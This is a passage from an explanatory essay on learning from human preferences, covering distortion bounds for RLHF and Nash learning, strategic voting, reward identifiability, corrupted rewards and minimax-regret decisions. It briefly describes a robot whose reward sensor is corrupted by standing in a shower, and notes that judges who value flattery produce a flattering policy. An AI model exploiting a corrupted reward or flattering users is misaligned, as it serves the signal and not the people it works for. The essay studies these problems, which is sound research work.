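Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mixture of answers, and each player's score is their win rate minus their loss rate. The model learns an equilibrium mixture, which in the three-person cycle gives each answer a third of the time. An equilibrium mixture wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture, including the one with the highest average utility. A mixture with less than 1/2.34 of that utility couldn't win so often against it.

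The guarantees for standard training are weaker. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so the same results apply to both. For β = 4.6:

| Method | Any mixture of answers allowed | Model must stay close to its starting version |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

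The second column matters because developers usually limit how far training can move a model. In the exponential case, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards for the other answers then mainly reflect how they compare with that one, but those rewards are used to choose among the other answers. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited.

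*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch rather than from RLHF itself. If the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's answers, a version of RLHF that clips rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can meet this condition by collecting new comparisons of the starting model's answers instead of reusing an old dataset.

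### What the distortion bounds assume

Much of the protection comes from limiting utilities to between 0 and 1. In the previous section, A's opponents could prefer B by any amount, so a 70% majority for A didn't show which answer had the higher average utility. With the limit and β = 4.6, the same majority guarantees that A's average is at least 0.13 higher than B's. With β = 10, it doesn't guarantee that A's average is higher at all. If 76% of users favour A by 0.25 and 24% favour B by 1, A still gets 70% of the votes, but B's average is higher by 0.05. The anonymous votes on this pair don't reveal β.

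The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If every answer in the earlier 19/81 example gave everyone 1 more unit of utility, people would make the same choices, but A would be only 1.1 times as good as the others instead of 2.3 times.

A low distortion also doesn't protect against contamination. If people choose long answers because of a bias, the utilities in these theorems include that bias, so even a method with a distortion of 1 would maximize the biased utilities.

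### Guarantees for groups

A good average can hide poor results for some users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the Nash-learning guarantee to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method learns a separate mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted combination of the mixtures for their groups. It needs only one comparison per user, though the smallest groups require the most data.

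For each group, the method's distortion approaches the same limit as before, which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. The distortion can approach 1 if almost everyone in the group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it. The developer must know which group each user belongs to during training and use, and the worst-case limit doesn't improve if group membership is unrelated to preferences.

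Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate comparisons and to measure utility. In the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which learns one mixture for everybody, was worse for that group than random choice. The researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so their method's advantage might be smaller for groups chosen without that information.

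### When people know the rule

The discussion so far has assumed that people report their preferences honestly. Once they know how a developer will combine their reports, they may have a reason not to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem among the field's basic impossibility results. The theorem applies to any rule that always selects a single winner from people's rankings and allows at least three answers to win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, someone can, in at least one situation, get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

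In the original ten-judge example, C wins the Borda count by 14 points to 13. If one of the six judges who favour A falsely ranks C last, A and C tie. If two do, A wins by 13 points to 12.

If all six do it, the developer sees the same rankings as when those judges really did change their minds about B. Because an honest low ranking of C looks the same as a strategic one, even a complete set of rankings no longer identifies individual preferences.

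The same incentive exists in pairwise feedback, because standard training ranks answers by their Borda count. Someone who wants A to win should pick B over C when asked to compare them, even if they prefer C. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but companies, campaigners or users with a stake in the model's answers might.

Measuring how strongly people feel also gives them an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the developer infers the strength of each person's preference from how consistently they choose, then averages across people. Someone who would honestly pick A 70% of the time can gain influence by picking it every time.

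Some rules remove these incentives. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes random dictatorship as its main example. This rule picks a person at random and follows their first choice, so nobody gains by lying. In the running example, the model would give A 70% of the time and B 30%. But the rule ignores everything except first choices. If ten people have ten different favourites but share a close second choice, the model will never give that second choice, even though all ten could have accepted it.

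### Axioms and politics

Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments", and choosing which to give up is one too. According to An and Du, designers of machine-learning systems often make such choices implicitly, because a training loss acts as a voting rule whether or not they examine it as one. They treat how to govern alignment objectives as an open problem.

Some researchers hope to settle the choice with axioms. *The Sign Estimator* cites a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi, who gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. Harsanyi assumed that individual and collective preferences both satisfy standard axioms for choosing between gambles, and that the collective is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He showed that collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the axioms don't determine the weights. In the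 three-person cycle, giving the third person a weight of 2 instead of 1 changes the winner from B to C.

Other axioms are less contentious. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites work on "clone-robust" methods, which are meant to keep near-copies of an answer from distorting the result. In the original ten-judge example, A beats C by two votes if B is absent. With B present, C leads the Borda count by one point, and with two copies of B, C leads by four. Hardly anyone would want the choice between A and C to depend on how many copies of a worse answer the developer included.

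Axioms are useful for ruling out arbitrary results and for showing people what a rule commits them to. They are less useful for settling disputes where different rules favour different people. Majority voting favours the 80% of students who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, while adding up utilities favours the 20% who need it. Choosing between these rules distributes influence over the model, so the choice is political even if each rule has an axiomatic defence. Letting users vote on the rule could make the choice more legitimate, but someone would first have to choose a rule for counting that vote.

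## Which ambiguities matter for decisions

A developer choosing between answers A and B may not need to know everything people want, because much of what feedback leaves undetermined doesn't affect the choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats an ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if all the reward functions that fit unlimited data give the same result in that use.

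### Rewards that recommend the same policy

The simplest harmless changes are adding the same constant to every reward and multiplying every reward by a positive number. Neither changes which of two answers scores higher. A less obvious one, potential shaping, applies when a choice affects what happens next. It gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

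γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today.

Suppose a robot looks after a room that is either messy or tidy, and γ is 0.9. The original reward is 1 for each step in which a tidy room stays tidy. The last two columns show this reward after potential shaping, with a potential of zero for the messy room.

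| Step | Original reward | Φ(tidy) = 10 | Φ(tidy) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy room stays messy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Messy room becomes tidy | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Tidy room stays tidy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tidy room becomes messy | 0 | −10 | 10 |

In the last column, the robot gets 10 for messing up a tidy room, but its best policy is still to keep the room tidy. Keeping it tidy forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Messing it up is worth 10 if the robot leaves the mess, and 18.1 if it tidies up on the next step and then keeps the room tidy. The three rewards have the same best policy because the potentials cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

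Some uses tolerate these changes and others don't:

| Use of the reward | Constant per step | Positive scaling | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy for a task that never ends | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| The same, with a different discount factor | Harmless | Harmless | Can matter |
| Finding the best policy when the task can end early | Can matter | Harmless | Harmless if ending has zero potential |
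| Training with a penalty for departing from the starting model | Harmless | Can matter | Harmless |
| Predicting the total reward | Matters | Matters | Harmless only if the starting state has zero potential |

For example, if γ falls to 0.5, the last column of the robot table leads to the wrong policy, because keeping the room tidy is then worth 4 and messing it up is worth 10.

The scale of the rewards matters for language models because developers usually penalise departures from the starting version. Suppose a model initially gives A and B equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the reward for A is 0.85 higher than for B, training makes the model give A 70% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 85%.

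Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study leave only ambiguities that don't affect which policy is best in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal the distances, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

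These results assume that people's choices follow the stated model, so they don't cover biases such as one towards longer answers.

### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that does no harm during training can become harmful later. Suppose that answer A solves the user's problem half of the time, and answer B is always worth 0.4. We learn from the user's choices that A is worth 0.5 on average, but not how its value depends on whether it works. Two rewards that fit are:

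| | Reward if A works | Reward if A fails | Value of A when it works 50% of the time | Value of A when it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both rewards favour A at first. If A then improves so that it works 90% of the time, a model using the learned reward will switch to B.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data reveal only the average reward of each action, the learned reward could give an action any value once the probabilities of its consequences change. The result depends on allowing rewards to vary with an action's consequences. Judges who see the consequences can avoid this ambiguity, but their comparisons still don't reveal the value of consequences that never occurred in training.

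Data from several environments can help. If we observed the average value of A when it works 50% of the time and when it works 90% of the time, only the true reward in the table would fit both averages.

### Judging results or judging decisions

What people's judgements reveal also depends on the criterion they use. Developers who ask people to compare short segments of an agent's behaviour usually assume that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proposes that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones available.

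In one of their examples, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with an even chance of winning some points or losing 10. Gambling is better if a win pays 11 and worse if it pays 9. But someone who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases, so their comparisons don't show whether the agent should gamble. Someone who judges by regret will rate winning and losing equally, since the decision was the same, and will rank both above playing safe if a win pays 11 and below it if a win pays 9.

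Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this second kind identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so they beat all others and show the best actions in each state.

Partial return has other problems, which remain even if people's choices are noisy. Suppose an agent gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent should avoid the goal forever. But the change adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so comparisons between them don't change. Knox and colleagues report that this made learning from partial return fail catastrophically in simple simulated tasks unless they used a workaround. If each segment is a single step, as is common with language models, comparisons based on partial return also can't reveal the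 discount factor.

Skalse and colleagues get more favourable results because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths. Adding a constant to the reward at each step changes the returns of such segments by different amounts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added comparisons that help identify the constant, and learning from partial return then led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset.

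The guarantee for regret holds only in the environment where people made their judgements. In the gambling example, if people always choose the segment with lower regret, a prize of 11 and a prize of 100 produce the same comparisons. If the chance of winning then falls to 30%, the gamble is worth −3.7 with the smaller prize and 23 with the larger one.

It also requires people to judge by regret and to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues tested the first assumption by asking crowd workers to compare segments from a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with a regret model led to better policies. But people may not recognise good decisions. If most judges think that flattery is the best way to help someone, their feedback will identify a policy that flatters.

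### When any corruption is possible

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe a reward which may differ from the true one in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They define regret as the true reward the best policy would have earned over the agent's whole run, minus the true reward the agent did earn. They prove that if the observed reward can be wrong in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could have.

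The proof pairs each world with one in which the true rewards are reversed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reversed world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both.

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and the true rewards add up to 90 under the best policy and 10 under the worst. An agent that earns 70 in the first world must earn 30 in the second:

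| | First world | Reversed world |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy earns | 90 | 90 |
| Agent earns | 70 | 30 |
| Regret | 20 | 60 |

Whatever the agent does, its two regrets add up to 80, so one of them is at least 40.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a robot that receives the maximum observed reward when it stands in a shower. The shower may be short-circuiting its sensor. But if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one, and the robot cannot determine from its observations which reward is corrupt.

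To do better, they assume that designers have ensured that some states are uncorrupted and know an upper limit on how many of the others are corrupt. The first assumption gives the agent some rewards it can trust. They prove that even with these and other favourable assumptions, an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption can have nearly the largest possible regret. Adding randomness to the agent's choices can help if states with high true rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

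### Choosing when the ranking is uncertain

We can often rule out the most extreme kinds of corruption. In the running example, A leads by 0.85 in the Bradley–Terry score. Suppose we can defend the claim that bias contributes between −1.15 and 1.85 to this lead. The intended advantage of A over B then lies between −1 and 2, so we don't know which answer is better, but we know how much we could lose:

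| Choice | Regret if B is better by 1 | Regret if A is better by 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If A's advantage lies between −L and U, choosing A with probability U/(L + U) limits expected regret to LU/(L + U). This is the minimax-regret choice, meaning it has the smallest worst-case expected regret. If we know only that both answers are worth between 0 and 1, then L and U are both 1, and the minimax-regret choice is a coin flip. It limits expected regret to one half, which matches the bound that Everitt and colleagues prove.

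The cap applies to expected regret, so we could still lose 1 or 2 in a single case. If the difference in value is the same for every user, a developer who serves many users could limit the average loss to 2/3 by giving A to two-thirds of them.

Rules other than minimax regret are also reasonable. If we thought every advantage between −1 and 2 was equally likely, always choosing A would lose 1/6 on average and mixing would lose 1/3. We can't learn from the votes whether that prior is right.

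Another rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst-case value. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) criticises it as too conservative. If B is the current answer and we know its value, maximin keeps B, because A might be worse. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that a policy maker using maximin to choose between a new policy and the status quo would keep the status quo regardless of the data. If neither value is known, maximin can also favour mixing the options. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two actions where choosing each half the time gives the best worst-case value.

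Montiel Olea and colleagues show that it can be impossible to eliminate any decision rule as clearly bad. A rule is dominated if another rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. When the data are normally distributed and can't settle which option is better, no rule for using them is dominated, not even one that always picks the answer with fewer votes.

Small samples can also reduce the need to randomise. According to *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), the minimax-regret rule randomises only if the identified set is large relative to sampling error. Otherwise, random variation in the data makes the choice unpredictable enough. But *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the best rule for average squared regret always divides the population between the two options, however narrow the identified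 set is.

### Asking another question or giving a safer answer

Asking people another question can help more than any way of mixing A and B. Regan and Boutilier consider asking whether a reward is at least some number, which a developer can present as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. They use the minimax-regret solution to decide what to ask about, and in their tests they found near-optimal policies while most rewards were still known only imprecisely.

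In our example, asking whether A's advantage is at least zero would settle the choice. Asking whether it is at least 0.5, the middle of the range, would leave the choice unsettled if the answer is no, because the advantage could then be anywhere between −1 and 0.5, and expected regret could still be as high as 1/3. The best question is about the point where the decision changes, even though a question about the middle would divide the range more evenly.

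By the minimax-regret standard, a question that settles the choice is worth asking if the burden of asking it is less than 2/3 on the same scale, assuming people answer correctly.

The developer may also have a third option, such as a short answer that offers more detail on request. Suppose this is always 0.5 worse than whichever of A and B is better. Its regret is then 0.5 whatever people want, below the 2/3 from mixing. If it were 0.8 worse, mixing would be the better choice. The developer would need to know this shortfall to choose between them, but votes that favour long answers may make the short one look worse than it is.

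### Learning from feedback that leaves several rewards possible

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the possible rewards. For example, a comparison excludes every reward under which the rejected behaviour is better than the chosen one. They then choose the output whose worst-case loss over all the remaining rewards is smallest, whereas most methods arbitrarily pick one of those rewards and treat it as the truth. They also report the worst-case loss, so a developer can see whether the feedback is informative enough for the intended use.

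The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the feedback and returns the midpoint, which can't be wrong by more than half the distance between them. With enough data, the error is very unlikely to exceed this limit by more than a small tolerance. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

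One test of Rob-ReL used a simulated driver who values three kinds of object along a road. The driver's true preference for the first policy was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the possible values to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have produced an error of 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which policy the driver prefers, even though all of it was correct. By the earlier formula, a developer who had to choose could limit expected regret to about 0.386 by using the first policy 62% of the time.

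The guarantee requires every comparison to be correct. A single wrong comparison can exclude the true reward, and then the reported limit on the error no longer holds. If the person demonstrates a task instead of making comparisons, we have to know how far their behaviour might fall short of the best possible.

### Training against a misspecified source of votes

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) allow for the votes themselves being misleading. They assume that, for every pair of answers, the observed vote share is within a distance ρ of the share that an ideal source of judgements would give. If ρ is 0.075, an observed share of 70% means the ideal share is between 62.5% and 77.5%. They then train the model against whichever source within these limits is worst for it.

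They prove that the worst-case training loss equals the ordinary loss plus

ρ × β × average change in log-odds

The last term measures how far training has moved the model's relative probabilities for two answers, in either direction, and β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. The formula holds because the worst source shifts each vote share by ρ against the answer that training has favoured. For a single fixed pair, training then fits the allowed share closest to an even split, which is 62.5% here. If ρ were 0.2 or more, an even split would be allowed and the model would learn no preference between A and B.

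Their training method is guaranteed to approach a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the robust loss. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of judgements it needs. The proof covers simple models that choose from a finite list of answers, and doesn't guarantee the best possible model.

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated prompts with 12 possible answers each. They biased the votes towards redundant answers by up to 7.5 percentage points whenever redundancy conflicted with the true reward. The table compares their results with those of a model that training leaves completely unchanged, whose loss is log 2, or 0.6931, whatever people want:

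| Training | Loss on ideal votes | Worst-case loss | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary, plus a general penalty for moving away from the starting model | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |
| None | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0 |

The robust method improved the worst case mainly by leaving the model almost unchanged, so the model learned almost nothing from the votes. This may be sensible if the votes are that unreliable. To keep nearly all of the true reward that ordinary training achieved, Li and colleagues had to reduce ρ to 2.5% of the actual limit on the bias.

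### Where a limit on the bias could come from

Both methods, like reward-robust reinforcement learning in general, need a limit on the ambiguity before they start. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as assuming that the unknown reward lies in a "prescribed uncertainty set". A limit that is too tight may exclude the true preference, while one that is too loose may make learning nothing the safest policy.

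In their simulation, Li and colleagues knew how large the bias was. For real feedback, they suggest choosing ρ by testing the model on held-out data, by measuring how much annotators disagree, or by deciding how much risk is acceptable. The first two would miss a bias that all the annotators share, and the third doesn't measure the size of the bias.

We also can't assume that the bias is small. Everitt and colleagues considered the assumption that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, but rejected it because it fails in all their examples. The robot in the shower, for instance, observes the highest possible reward when the true reward may be zero.

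Experiments can sometimes limit how large a bias could be, even when no right answers are known. In the second round of the lawyers' comparisons, the version written to be excellent faced longer rivals. If length helps the longer answer equally in both rounds, it contributes about 0.56 to the excellent version's original lead of 0.86 in the Bradley–Terry score. Even if this entire effect is bias, the excellent version still leads by 0.30. This conclusion also assumes that lawyers don't undervalue length and that no other bias matters.

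A developer could also ask how large a bias would have to be to change the decision. Montiel Olea and colleagues do this for studies that may have omitted an important variable, by calculating how much bias policy makers could tolerate before they should start to hedge. In the running example, a bias of more than 0.85 towards A would reverse the ranking. Experiments might show that the effect of length is smaller than this, but they can't rule out a large bias from a feature that nobody thought to vary.
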